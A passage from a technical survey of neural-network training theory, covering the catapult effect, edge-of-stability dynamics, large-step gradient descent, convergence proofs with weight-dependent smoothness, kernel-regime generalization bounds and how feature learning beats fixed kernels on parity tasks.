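The loss grows ninefold in two steps. But the kernel shrinks by an amount proportional to f², so the larger the error, the faster the kernel falls. By the third step λ is below 2/η ≈ 0.67, the level at which a fixed kernel would be stable. From the fourth step on, each step multiplies f by about 0.8, and the kernel settles near 0.06. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect, because the large error throws the parameters into a flatter region. (The loss already falls at the third step, while λ is still too high, because the term η²f²/m temporarily offsets part of the overshoot.)

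With a fixed kernel, every step would multiply f by 1 − 3 = −2. After four steps the output would be 16 and the loss 128, and both would keep growing. The infinite-width limit has the same divergence, because m goes to infinity while the number of steps stays fixed, so all the terms containing 1/m vanish. At finite width, those terms start to matter as the output grows. The output doubles in size at each step, so f² becomes comparable to m after about log₂√m steps, which is 3 or 4 steps for 100 neurons and 10 for a million. Extra width therefore delays the catapult but does not prevent it. To include the catapult in a large-width limit, Lewkowycz and colleagues let the number of steps grow like log m. The kernel then changes by an amount that does not shrink with width, whereas Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant under gradient flow in the infinite-width limit.

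The one-step bound still holds here. When η is above 2/λ, it does not guarantee a decrease in the loss, regardless of how it accounts for the network's curvature, and the loss does rise at first.

The recovery is possible only up to η = 4/λ, because above that the factor ηλ − 4 in the second formula is positive and the kernel grows instead of shrinking. With η = 5 it goes from 1 to 1.05, 1.93 and 4.07 in three steps, and the run diverges. Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three ranges of step size in wide fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with squared loss. For ReLU networks the upper limit was about 12, rather than 4, divided by the initial kernel eigenvalue. The boundary at 2/λ becomes sharper as the width grows, according to the *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023). *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large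 learning rate phase* (2020) reports a catapult effect under the logistic and exponential losses too, depending on how the classes separate.

The model explains how training can avoid diverging when the step size is too large from the start. It does not explain progressive sharpening, because its kernel can only decrease when η is below 4/λ. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the sharpness usually started well below the threshold and rose to it.

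### Why the sharpness stops rising

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, show that an oscillation along the sharpest direction lowers the sharpness for almost any smooth loss. Write S for the sharpness and v for the top eigenvector. If the parameters sit a distance x from a reference point along v, a quadratic approximation gives an extra gradient of Sxv. The next term in the Taylor expansion is

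½x²∇S,

where ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness with respect to the parameters. A gradient step moves against this term, so it lowers the sharpness. Because the term contains x², its sign is the same on both sides of the oscillation, and its effect accumulates while the main oscillation cancels out.

A loss with two parameters shows the feedback. Let

L(x, s) = ½sx² − s,

so that s is the sharpness when x is near zero. A gradient step gives x′ = (1 − ηs)x and s′ = s + η(1 − x²/2). With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20. While x is small, s rises by about 0.1 per step. When it reaches 21, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so x oscillates and grows. Once |x| exceeds √2, s starts to fall. It continues to fall until some time after it has dropped below 20, when x has shrunk again, and the cycle restarts. Damian and colleagues show that in the limit of small steps the equations are those of a predator-prey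 model, in which neither population can grow without limit.

In a real network, the loss can continue to fall along many other directions. Damian and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, gradient descent stays close to a path that minimises the loss subject to the constraint S ≤ 2/η. The oscillation cancels the part of a step that would push the sharpness over the limit and leaves the rest. This fits the run in which Cohen and colleagues cut the step size, because a smaller η loosens the constraint.

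The analysis assumes progressive sharpening and does not explain it. It also assumes that only one eigenvalue reaches the threshold, whereas Cohen and colleagues measured several that each rose and then levelled off near 2/η. The constrained path may end at a point with positive loss, so the result does not prove that the loss converges to zero.

Cohen and colleagues simplify the problem by giving up on the individual oscillations and predicting only their average. Suppose x averages zero and its square averages σ². The average gradient is then ∇L + ½σ²∇S, and the smoothed path follows

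dθ/dt = −∇L − ½σ²∇S.

This is called a central flow. Because the sharpness is observed to stay at 2/η, its rate of change along the flow must be zero, which gives σ² = 2a/b with a = −∇L·∇S and b = ‖∇S‖². The oscillation is therefore just strong enough to cancel progressive sharpening.

Substituting this value shows how training can progress while the loss goes up and down. Along the central flow,

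dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² + a²/b,

and the right-hand side is never positive, because a² is at most b‖∇L‖². The loss at the smoothed position thus falls steadily. The measured loss is higher by about σ²/η on average, because the parameters are bouncing between the walls of a valley. A rise in the measured loss can mean only that the bouncing has become stronger.

The derivation is informal, and Cohen and colleagues rely on experiments to support it. They solved the flow numerically for several practical architectures and found that it accurately predicted the smoothed loss over long runs, for gradient descent and for RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step. An ordinary gradient flow takes a different path once the sharpness reaches the threshold, as does a well-known correction that adds a penalty on the squared gradient. The theory covers only full-batch training so far, and it also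 takes progressive sharpening as given.

Rigorous results exist for simpler losses. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a function on which gradient descent provably ends at a point with sharpness just below 2/η. They also observed that gradient descent's path can bifurcate, or split into branches, and *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) takes up this approach.

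### Logistic regression: a loss that rises first and ends lower

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* that gradient descent on a linear classifier converges faster with large steps. The model has weights w and inputs xᵢ of length at most 1, and the loss is the logistic loss averaged over N examples. They assume a margin κ > 0, meaning that some unit vector w* satisfies yᵢ xᵢ·w* ≥ κ for every example.

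With a single example no step is too large, because every step moves the output further to the correct side. With several examples, the loss can rise only if a change in the weights that improves the output on one example worsens it on another. This can happen with the inputs (0.05, 0.999) and (0.05, −0.499), both with label +1. From zero weights, a step with η = 10 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.65. A step with η = 100 increases the second weight so much that the second example ends up far on the wrong side, and the loss rises to 3.06. However, increasing the first weight improves the output on both examples, so this weight grows at every step whatever the second weight does. Eventually it is large enough that both examples are classified correctly.

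Wu and colleagues prove that this always happens. The number of unstable steps is at most of order η/κ² or N/κ², whichever is larger, up to logarithms. As soon as the loss drops to 1/η, it falls at every later step, and after t more steps it is of order 1/(κ²ηt), again up to logarithms. A larger η thus prolongs the unstable phase but speeds up the stable one. For a budget of T steps, with T at least 120N/κ² and N at least 3, the choice η = κ²T/120 balances the two and gives

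L ≤ 480 ln²(κ⁴T²)/(κ⁴T²).

The loss therefore falls roughly as 1/T², instead of the 1/T found earlier for a small fixed step. With κ = 0.5, N = 100 and T = 48,000, the formula gives η = 100, which guarantees a loss of at most 0.0012. The same paper's bound for η = 1 is 0.0075. With ten times as many steps, the two bounds fall to 0.000018 and 0.0012 respectively.

The unstable phase is necessary for this gain. For pairs of inputs like those in the example, Wu and colleagues prove that a run whose loss never rises cannot get below c/t after t steps, where c depends only on κ. Restricting training to steps that always lower the loss, as the one-step bound does, therefore makes it slower here.

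The proof does not use the descent lemma. Like the proof of Ji and Telgarsky, it tracks the squared distance from the weights to a reference point with small loss. Each step adds η²‖∇L‖² to this squared distance, and controlling that term ordinarily requires a small η. Wu and colleagues control it by moving the reference point further out, by η/(2κ) in the direction w*. Every gradient step makes progress in that direction, at a rate of at least κ times the average slope of the loss. Since that slope is at most 1, the extra progress cancels the added term for any η. Moving the reference point also adds a term of order η/(κ²t) to the bound on the average loss.

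The kernel is fixed here because the model is linear. In the two-layer model of Lewkowycz and colleagues, the kernel had to shrink because the squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so its gradient grows in proportion to the error. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, which keeps the overshoot bounded. The step-size limit for a fixed kernel is therefore sharp for the squared loss but not for the logistic loss.

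Wu and colleagues extend the result to the one-hidden-layer ReLU network of Du and colleagues, with the margin defined as in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem. The network must stay in the kernel regime even though large steps move the weights a long way, so the required width grows as η². For κ = 0.5 and η = 100, it is more than 6 × 10¹⁶ neurons. The 1/T² rate requires a width that grows as T². When each step uses one random example, their bounds show no gain from large step sizes beyond logarithmic factors. The theory does not explain progressive sharpening, because it defines the unstable phase by a rising loss and not by the sharpness.

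### Smoothness constants that depend on the weights

Other proofs still require the loss to fall at every step but don't assume one smoothness constant for all values of the weights. They let the smoothness depend on the weights and bound how it changes along the path. One example is the local descent lemma of Xu and colleagues. Theorems in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) and *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) extend the idea to nonlinear networks.

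| | Networks | Step size | Rate | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Two-layer linear | At most 1 over the current smoothness constant | Geometric | Global minimum |
| Wang | Many architectures, with one very wide block | Below 2 over a local smoothness constant | Varies with λmin at each step | Near a stationary point |
| Mu and Klabjan | Fully connected with h layers, any width | Shrinks as the weights grow | Squared gradient of order T^(−1/h) | Stationary point, possibly at infinity |

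For two-layer linear networks, the theorem of Xu and colleagues requires a loss that is smooth and strongly convex as a function of the product of the two weight matrices, with a minimum of zero. The starting weights must also give a positive PL constant. Random weights from any continuous distribution meet this condition with probability one if the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as inputs and outputs combined. The step size can grow by at most a factor of √(1 + η₀²) per step, where η₀ is the first step size, because the local smoothness constant shrinks as the loss falls.

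Near the minimum, the best guarantee is that each step multiplies the loss by at most about 1 − (μ/β)(α₁/α₂), where μ and β are the PL and smoothness constants of the original loss, and α₁ and α₂ are lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of the kernel along the path. Earlier results for the squared loss had (α₁/α₂)² in place of α₁/α₂. If this ratio is 0.1, the new bound guarantees the same decrease in about a tenth as many steps.

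For the two-parameter network x₁x₂ with target 1, starting at (2, 0), the bounds are α₁ = 4 and α₂ ≈ 6.8. With these bounds, the theorem's PL constant is positive only if η₀ is below about 0.066. The kernel near the solution is about 4.5, so the fixed-kernel limit would be about 0.45. The theorem's limit is nearly seven times smaller, but it guarantees that training reaches a global minimum.

**General architectures.** Wang's theorem covers networks built from smooth blocks, including attention, convolution and normalisation, so it applies to a standard form of transformer. The loss is the squared loss averaged over N examples. One block must be wide enough for the Jacobian to have full rank, but the others can be narrow. In the main example, the wide block needs more than Nd hidden neurons, where d is the dimension of both inputs and outputs. This is far below the powers of N in the kernel-regime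 theorems, but for 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, it is still more than 150 million neurons.

The proof replaces a lower bound on λmin with a weaker fact. For almost all inputs and starting weights, after a tiny rescaling of the blocks, λmin is positive at every step, because the parameters at which it vanishes form a set of measure zero that gradient descent avoids. If M is the local smoothness constant and λₛ is the value of λmin at step s, that step multiplies the loss by at most

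1 − 2η(1 − ηM/2)λₛ/N.

This is the one-step bound with a different kernel at each step. The step size must be below (2 − δ)/M for a chosen δ > 0, must be at most 1, and must avoid finitely many exceptional values.

Every factor is below 1, but their product need not go to zero. If the factors were 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on, the loss would never fall below half its starting value. Wang therefore proves only that gradient descent reaches a region where the gradient is smaller than a chosen ε. Outside the exceptional set, every stationary point is a global minimum, since Jᵀg = 0 implies g = 0 when K is positive definite. But gradient descent can approach a point inside the set without ever entering it, so these results do not prove convergence to a global minimum.

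The permitted step size also depends on ε. To keep the path in a bounded region, Wang assumes that the gradient steps do not point too strongly away from some stationary point. Every continuously differentiable loss satisfies this condition with some constant, but the general constant makes the region's radius grow like 1/ε. M is a polynomial that increases with the radius, so the permitted step size shrinks as a power of ε unless the loss has a more favourable shape. Under further assumptions on the starting weights and the architecture, the permitted step size depends on the depth and on the narrower dimension of each weight matrix, but not on the largest width.

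**Any width and any starting point.** Mu and Klabjan assume least about the network. The activations must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and the loss must be smooth in the outputs, just as in the one-step bound. There is no condition on the width, the data or the starting weights. In a network with h layers, the gradient of the output with respect to one layer contains the product of the other h − 1 layers. The kernel contains products of two such gradients, so it can grow like the weight norm to the power 2h − 2. Mu and Klabjan prove that the smoothness of the loss obeys a polynomial bound of the same degree, and they set

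ηₜ = 1/[C(1 + √Lₜ)(1 + ‖Wₜ‖ + … + ‖Wₜ‖^(2h−2))],

where Lₜ is the current loss, ‖Wₜ‖ the norm of all the weights, and C an explicit constant. The loss then falls at every step by at least ηₜ/(2h) times the squared gradient.

The weights may grow without limit, so the step size may shrink towards zero. The hard part is showing that it does not shrink too fast. Mu and Klabjan bound the growth of the weights and conclude that the smallest squared gradient in T steps is at most of order T^(−1/h), where h is the number of layers. For four layers, making this bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many steps. If the weights stay bounded, a constant step size gives the faster rate 1/T.

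The guaranteed steps are extremely small. The formula gives a step size of about 10⁻⁹ for two layers and 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for four, for a squared loss of 1 (without the factor ½), inputs no larger than 1, a widest layer of 512 neurons and a weight norm of 10. A vanishing gradient also does not imply a small loss. For example, the theorem covers the network x₁x₂ started at the origin, where the gradient is zero and the weights never move.

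Mu and Klabjan tested the form of the rule on CIFAR-10, replacing its constant with a tuned one. They trained networks with hidden layers of 512 neurons, using cross-entropy and random batches of 512 images. Training was faster and more stable with the adaptive step size than with constant step sizes of comparable magnitude. This supports letting the step size depend on the weight norm, but it does not test the guarantee, which requires full batches and the original, much smaller constant.

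Mu and Klabjan also varied the depth while keeping the number of parameters fixed, by reusing roughly the same weights in every layer. Deeper networks trained more slowly, except that the two-layer network started quickly but levelled off at a higher loss than the others. Over 1,000 epochs its weights kept growing while its loss hardly changed, which they interpret as convergence to a stationary point at infinity. The experiment agrees with the theorem that depth slows training, but it does not establish the exponent 1/h, and they leave open whether a better proof could remove the exponent.

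## Theorems on test error in the kernel regime and beyond it

The bounds so far concern the training loss and imply nothing about the test error, which is the average error on new examples from the same source. The kernel matrix K does not depend on the labels, so a positive λmin guarantees convergence whatever the labels are. If we label 10,000 images by tossing a coin, a wide enough network will fit every label but still mislabel about half of any new images labeled the same way.

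A theorem on test error therefore needs a further assumption. This assumption can link the labels to the kernel, or it can limit how far training moves the network from its starting point, so that the network could not have fitted arbitrary labels. In the kernel regime, the two assumptions are nearly equivalent.

### A bound that depends on the labels

Arora and colleagues prove such a bound for the one-hidden-layer ReLU network of Du and colleagues, started from small weights so that its initial outputs are almost zero. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and change by no more than the prediction does. If the network is wide enough and trains for long enough, then with high probability its test loss is at most

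√(2yᵀK⁻¹y/N),

plus a term of order √(log(N/λ₀)/N). Here K is the infinite-width kernel matrix and λ₀ its smallest eigenvalue. λ₀ still affects the required width and training time, but in the bound itself it appears only inside a logarithm.

The proof first shows that yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared distance between the initial and final parameters. With a fixed kernel and zero initial outputs, the residual after k steps is −(I − ηK)ᵏy, so the next step moves the parameters by ηJᵀ(I − ηK)ᵏy. These moves form a geometric series that sums to JᵀK⁻¹y, whose squared length is yᵀK⁻¹JJᵀK⁻¹y = yᵀK⁻¹y.

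It then shows that a network whose weights stay within a distance B of their initial values cannot fit random labels well. For random signs εᵢ, the largest value of (1/N) Σᵢ εᵢf(xᵢ) that a linear model can reach within that distance is (B/N)‖Jᵀε‖. The average of this maximum over the signs is the Rademacher complexity of the functions within reach. It is at most B/√(2N), because the average of ‖Jᵀε‖² = εᵀKε is the trace of K, which is N/2 for this network. A standard theorem limits the gap between test and training loss to twice the Rademacher complexity plus a small term. Setting B² = yᵀK⁻¹y and the training loss to zero gives the bound.

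In terms of the eigenvectors of K, yᵀK⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢᵀy)²/λᵢ, so a label component of a given size adds more to the sum when its eigenvalue is small. For the earlier matrix K = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], the labels (1, 1) lie along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.8 and give 2/1.8 ≈ 1.11. The labels (1, −1) lie along the other eigenvector and give 2/0.2 = 10. Training fits both sets perfectly, but the parameters must move three times as far to give the two similar inputs opposite labels as to give them the same label.

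For coin-toss labels, the average of yᵀK⁻¹y is the sum of all the 1/λᵢ. The eigenvalues of this network's kernel matrix average ½, so their reciprocals average at least 2 and the sum is at least 2N. The bound is then about 2 or more, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. It should be useless here, because coin-toss labels can't be predicted. Real labels give a much smaller yᵀK⁻¹y because, as the alignment measurements showed, they have little weight on the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. When Arora and colleagues randomized a growing share of the labels in two-class MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks, the main term of the bound rose roughly in step with the test error.

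They also identify functions that the network provably learns. If y = (b·x)ᵖ, where p is 1 or an even number, then √(yᵀK⁻¹y) is at most 3p‖b‖ᵖ for any number of examples. With ‖b‖ = 1, the main term is at most 0.1 with 1,800 examples for a linear function and 28,800 for a fourth power. For a sum of such functions, the upper limits on √(yᵀK⁻¹y) add. Odd powers above 1 are excluded because this kernel's expansion in t = x·x′ contains only t and even powers of t.

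### Noisy labels and early stopping

These guarantees assume that the labels contain no errors. Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, point out that the bound of Arora and colleagues becomes vacuous when the labels are noisy. Independent noise of variance σ² has the same average squared component along every eigenvector of K, so it adds at least 2σ²N to the average of yᵀK⁻¹y. This keeps the main term of the bound above about 2σ no matter how many examples we collect.

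The remedy is to stop training before the network fits the noise. Suppose that in the 2 × 2 example the true targets are (1, 1) but the labels are (1.3, 0.7). The noise is then 0.3 times (1, −1), the slow direction. With η = 0.5 and zero initial outputs, each step again multiplies the error along (1, 1) by 0.1 and the error along (1, −1) by 0.9.

| Steps | Missing part of the signal | Fitted part of the noise | Squared distance from the true targets |
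|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.081 | 0.013 |
| At convergence | 0 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

The training loss falls at every step, but the network's squared error against the true function rises after the second step. At convergence, this error is 27 times its lowest value during training.

This example favours early stopping because the signal lies entirely in the fast direction and the noise entirely in the slow one. In general, noise has components in every direction, and how much early stopping helps depends on how much of the signal lies in the fast directions.

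To work this out for large training sets, recall that the eigenvalues of K/N approach a fixed sequence as N grows. Call it s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and suppose that sⱼ = j^(−q) for some q > 1. Each sⱼ belongs to an eigenfunction, which plays the part of an eigenvector for the whole input distribution. Write the target as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients cⱼ, and assume that

Σⱼ cⱼ²/sⱼ ≤ R²

for some constant R. The functions for which this sum is finite form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and the square root of the sum is the function's norm in that space. Without noise, yᵀK⁻¹y never exceeds the squared norm of the target.

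If the loss is an average over examples, by time t gradient flow has learned the directions with sⱼ above about 1/t. There are about t^(1/q) of these, and fitting the noise in each adds about σ²/N to the test error. The squared signal in the directions not yet learned adds at most R²/t. The total error is smallest when these two parts are about equal, at t ≈ N^(q/(q+1)), and is then of order N^(−q/(q+1)). For q = 2, N = 1,000 and σ = R = 1, the best stopping time is about 100, when the network has learned about ten directions and the error is of order 0.01.

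### Minimax-optimal rates

In *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, Yang and Li (2024) prove that a real network achieves this rate. Nonparametric regression means estimating a function from noisy values without assuming that a few parameters describe the function. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with biases and initially outputs zero. Training changes only the hidden layer, with a constant step size. The target must have a bounded norm in the kernel's RKHS. The inputs can follow any distribution that has a density on a bounded set, whereas earlier results of this kind needed a uniform distribution on a sphere or other restrictive conditions. Yang and Li also give a formula for the stopping time in terms of the eigenvalues of K and the noise level.

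The theorem still requires an unrealistic width. When sⱼ = j^(−q), the width must be of order N^(12.5q/(q+1)) d^(5/2), where d is the number of input coordinates. For q = 2 and N = 1,000, the first factor alone is 10²⁵. The error can also fall slowly as N grows. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and a network without biases, q = d/(d − 1), so in high dimensions the error falls only slightly faster than 1/√N.

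The rate N^(−q/(q+1)) is minimax-optimal for the class of functions whose RKHS norm is at most R. This means it is the fastest rate at which any learning method's worst-case error can fall as N grows, where the worst-case error is the method's average error on the hardest target function in the class. The kernel defines this class, so the result covers only functions that suit the kernel. It does not rule out a method that learns some of these functions faster.

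Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, extend the result to fully connected networks of any fixed depth with smooth, bounded activations such as tanh. They describe the class with two numbers. The first, b, measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel, through the condition that Σⱼ cⱼ²/sⱼ^(2b) is bounded. Setting b = ½ gives the class that Yang and Li use. The second, γ, measures how many directions the kernel offers, and equals 1/q when sⱼ = j^(−q). If 2b + γ > 1, the expected squared error falls as

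N^(−2b/(2b+γ)),

up to logarithms. With b = ½ this is the earlier rate, N^(−q/(q+1)).

For b = γ = ½ and N = 1,000, ignoring constants, gradient descent on the full training set takes about 100 steps and requires a width of about 10¹⁰ times d. Using one random example per step takes about 10,000 steps and a tenth of the computation, but requires a width of about 10¹² times d.

To prove the theorem, Zhou and colleagues compare the network's outputs with those of gradient descent under the infinite-width kernel, and show that after T steps the average squared difference is at most of order d(ηT)⁴/m. The proof does not use λmin. Training stops long before the small eigenvalues matter, so the theorem holds even if some of them are zero. The theorem also does not require the training loss to approach zero, which would be harmful under noise.

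The initialization weakens the claim about depth. The neurons of the last hidden layer start in cancelling pairs, like those in Zhu's proof, so the initial output is zero. As Zhou and colleagues note, this also cancels the initial gradients of all the lower layers. The infinite-width kernel is therefore that of the last hidden layer alone, and in the kernel regime the theorem in effect describes training one layer on top of fixed random ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees for networks that learn features remain an open problem.

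### Bounds from stability and from the training path

A different approach uses algorithmic stability, the property that replacing one training example would change the trained network very little. When this holds, the network's training and test losses must be close.

Richards and Kuzborskij apply it to networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, without comparing them to a kernel method. For a constant step size and T steps, with T at most of order N, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most of order (T/N)Δ, where

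Δ = min over W of [training loss at W + C‖W − W₀‖²/(ηT)].

W₀ is the starting point and C is a constant. If some weights at distance B from W₀ fit the data perfectly, then Δ is at most CB²/(ηT), so the gap is of order B²/N. The solution that the linearised network would reach is one candidate for these weights, and its B² is close to yᵀK⁻¹y when the initial outputs are near zero. This choice gives a bound like the one Arora and colleagues proved. The real network may have a perfect fit closer to W₀, in which case the new bound is smaller. The width must be of order T⁵. With noisy labels and T = N^a for some a below 1, the expected loss approaches its lowest possible value as N grows, provided that some weights at a bounded distance from W₀ achieve that value.

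The PL inequality, used in the convergence proofs for the squared loss, also gives a stability bound on the gap, of order λmax/λmin divided by N. Richards and Kuzborskij explain that this bound is not useful because, for typical random inputs in d dimensions, the condition number λmax/λmin grows like N/d, so the bound stays at about 1/d however much data we add.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, replace the fixed kernel with one that follows the whole training run. Their "loss path kernel" for two examples is the inner product of the two loss gradients, integrated over training time. For a loss between 0 and 1, the main term of their bound on the gap is

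Γ = (2/N) √(L(0) − L(T)) √(Σᵢ ∫ ‖∇ℓᵢ‖² dt),

where L is the average training loss, ℓᵢ the loss on example i, and the integral runs from time 0 to T.

Γ is small when a step that lowers the loss on one training example also lowers it on the others, and we would hope that such a step helps on new examples too. To compare two extreme cases, let D = L(0) − L(T) be the fall in training loss, which under gradient flow is the integral of ‖∇L‖². If every example has the same gradient at all times, the sum under the second root is ND and Γ = 2D/√N. If the gradients of different examples are perpendicular and equally long, averaging them shrinks the squared length by a factor of N, so the sum is N²D and Γ = 2D. The guaranteed test loss is then no better than before training.

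When Chen and colleagues bound Γ using only the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the tangent kernel, the bound again depends on the condition number. For labels of ±1, zero initial outputs and long training, it exceeds 1 even in the best case, λmax = λmin. As with the PL bound, these two eigenvalues are enough to prove convergence but not to guarantee anything about new data.

The theorem also assumes that the loss is Lipschitz and smooth in the parameters with fixed constants, which for most networks can hold only on a bounded region. For long runs, another term in the bound is as large as Γ. But Γ is easy to compute, and it tracked the measured gap in their experiments. In one experiment, they trained a network of 400 hidden neurons on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. An older bound based on weight norms gave 12,557 for that network. Γ also rose as they replaced more of the labels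 with random ones.

### Classification with a margin

For classifiers, Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, use stability to get a bound from the training curve alone. They study networks with L hidden layers and smooth activations, trained on the logistic loss averaged over the examples. If the network is wide enough and the step size satisfies the descent lemma, the expected gap is at most

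(2.2/N) × (the sum of the training losses at steps 0 to T − 1).

The faster the training loss falls, the smaller this sum is. For example, with 12,000 examples, 500 steps and an average training loss of 0.2 during the run, the limit is 0.018.

Here, unlike before, fast training implies a small test error. This is consistent with the coin-toss example, because the sum is small only if the labels are easy to fit. To make "easy to fit" precise, Taheri and colleagues assume, much as Ji and Telgarsky do, that the initial tangent kernel separates the classes with a margin κ. The sum then stays bounded up to logarithms, and after about N steps the test loss is of order e^(O(L))/(κ²N). Ji and Telgarsky's earlier theorem for one hidden layer gives 1/(κ²√N), so halving that bound takes four times as many examples rather than twice as many.

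When labels are coin tosses, Ji and Telgarsky's upper bound on the margin κ makes 1/(κ²N) at least 20, so the guarantee is vacuous. The required width is polylogarithmic in N but grows as κ^(−(6L+4)) for L hidden layers. With two hidden layers, halving the margin multiplies the required width by 65,536. On Fashion-MNIST, the computed bound closely tracked the measured gap, although Taheri and colleagues could not check whether their networks met the width condition.

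### Why a fixed kernel can need many examples

All the kernel-regime results above require the target to suit the kernel. A counting argument shows how much data a kernel method needs when the target does not.

Let each input have d coordinates, independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a set A of k coordinates, let the label f_A(x) be their product. Such a function is called a parity, and for k = 2 it is XOR. The number of possible sets is the binomial coefficient C(d, k).

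Two different parities are uncorrelated, because their product contains at least one coordinate exactly once, and that coordinate averages to zero. Each parity also has an average square of 1, so the parities are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of functions.

A kernel method that starts from zero always returns a weighted sum of the N functions K(xᵢ, ·), one for each training input. These functions depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Let V be the space that they span, which has dimension at most N, and let g₁, g₂, … be perpendicular functions of length 1 that span it. The part of f_A that lies in V has squared length

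p_A = Σⱼ (E[f_A gⱼ])²,

and the smallest mean squared error that any function in V can achieve on f_A is 1 − p_A. Now add up p_A over all the sets A. For each gⱼ, the squares (E[f_A gⱼ])² are squared components of gⱼ along perpendicular axes, so they sum to at most 1. The total is therefore at most N. The average of p_A over the C(d, k) sets is at most N/C(d, k), so the average error is at least

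1 − N/C(d, k).

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With d = 1,000 and k = 2 there are 499,500 pairs, so halving the error takes about 250,000 examples. With k = 3 it takes about 83 million. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network at infinite width does not change if we reorder the coordinates of both inputs in the same way, so all sets A of the same size are equally hard for this kernel.

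For XOR, order d² examples are sufficient as well as necessary. If we scale the inputs to length 1, the polynomial result of Arora and colleagues gives √(yᵀK⁻¹y) ≤ 6d. The main term of their bound is then √(72d²/N), which falls below any fixed positive level once N is a large enough multiple of d².

### How large steps find the right coordinates

A network that can change its features needs fewer examples, as Taheri and colleagues prove for XOR. Their network has one hidden layer of m neurons with a quadratic activation,

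f(x) = (1/2m) Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)².

Half of the output weights aᵢ are fixed at +1 and the other half at −1, and each coordinate of wᵢ starts as a random number of size about 1/√d. The loss is −y f(x), and the step size is η = m.

The average gradient takes one line to calculate. It depends on the inputs only through the averages of y xⱼxₖ, and since y = x₁x₂, these are zero unless j and k are 1 and 2. A step therefore leaves all the weights alone except the first two of each neuron:

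- if aᵢ = +1, both become w₁ + w₂;
- if aᵢ = −1, they become w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁.

Each step after that doubles them. With d = 1,000, all the weights start at about 0.03. After ten steps the first two are typically about 23, while the other 998 are unchanged and together contribute only about 1 to w·x. The neurons with aᵢ = +1 now add multiples of (x₁ + x₂)², which is zero when the two coordinates differ, and those with aᵢ = −1 subtract multiples of (x₁ − x₂)², which is zero when they agree, so the sign of the output is the correct label.

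Over these ten steps, a typical diagonal value of the tangent kernel grows about a thousandfold, so a theorem that requires an almost constant kernel does not apply to this run. Nearly all of the growth comes from the two coordinates that matter.

With finite batches the averages are not exact, and the sampling errors grow too. Taheri and colleagues prove that about log d steps still give almost perfect test accuracy if each batch has at least d log¹⁴ d examples. Ignoring the logarithm, this is a factor of d fewer than the d² examples needed in the kernel regime. But d log¹⁴ d is smaller than d² only when d exceeds about 10²⁴. The experiments give better evidence for practical sizes. With 20 neurons and batches of 3d examples, the number of steps needed to bring the test error below 1% grew logarithmically with d.

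### Parities, single neurons and polynomials

The kernel's disadvantage grows quickly with k, but training a network by gradient descent also becomes harder. At the start of training, each entry of the gradient is a correlation between the label and a fixed function. The counting argument shows that this correlation is tiny for almost every parity, so the gradient contains almost no information about which coordinates matter.

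Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by changing the inputs. Half of them are uniform as before. In the other half, the k relevant coordinates are either all positive or all negative. For odd k, the label in this second half has the same sign as each relevant coordinate, and gradient descent can use this correlation. Daniely and Malach prove that after one step, some neurons depend almost entirely on the sum of the relevant coordinates. The parity is a function of that sum, so the output layer can learn it from those neurons.

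No linear combination of features chosen in advance can do this efficiently. Suppose there are M features with values between −1 and 1, and output weights of norm at most B. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is at least 1 − y f(x), so its average on the uniform half is at least 1 minus B times the length of the vector of correlations between the label and the features. By the same counting as before, that vector has length at most √(M/C(d, k)) for at least one set A. The loss over both halves is then at least

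½ − (B/2)√(M/C(d, k)).

This argument is shorter than Daniely and Malach's proof and gives a slightly stronger result, with √C(d, k) in place of their 2ᵏ. Under their condition that d ≥ 16k, √C(d, k) is at least 4ᵏ. Both results imply that the number of features or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with k.

Their guarantee for the network holds only in very high dimensions. The error bound contains terms of order k⁸/√q and qk/√d, where q is half the number of neurons. The first term is small only if q is well above k¹⁶, and the second is then small only if d is well above k³⁴. Even for k = 3, that is more than 10¹⁶ coordinates.

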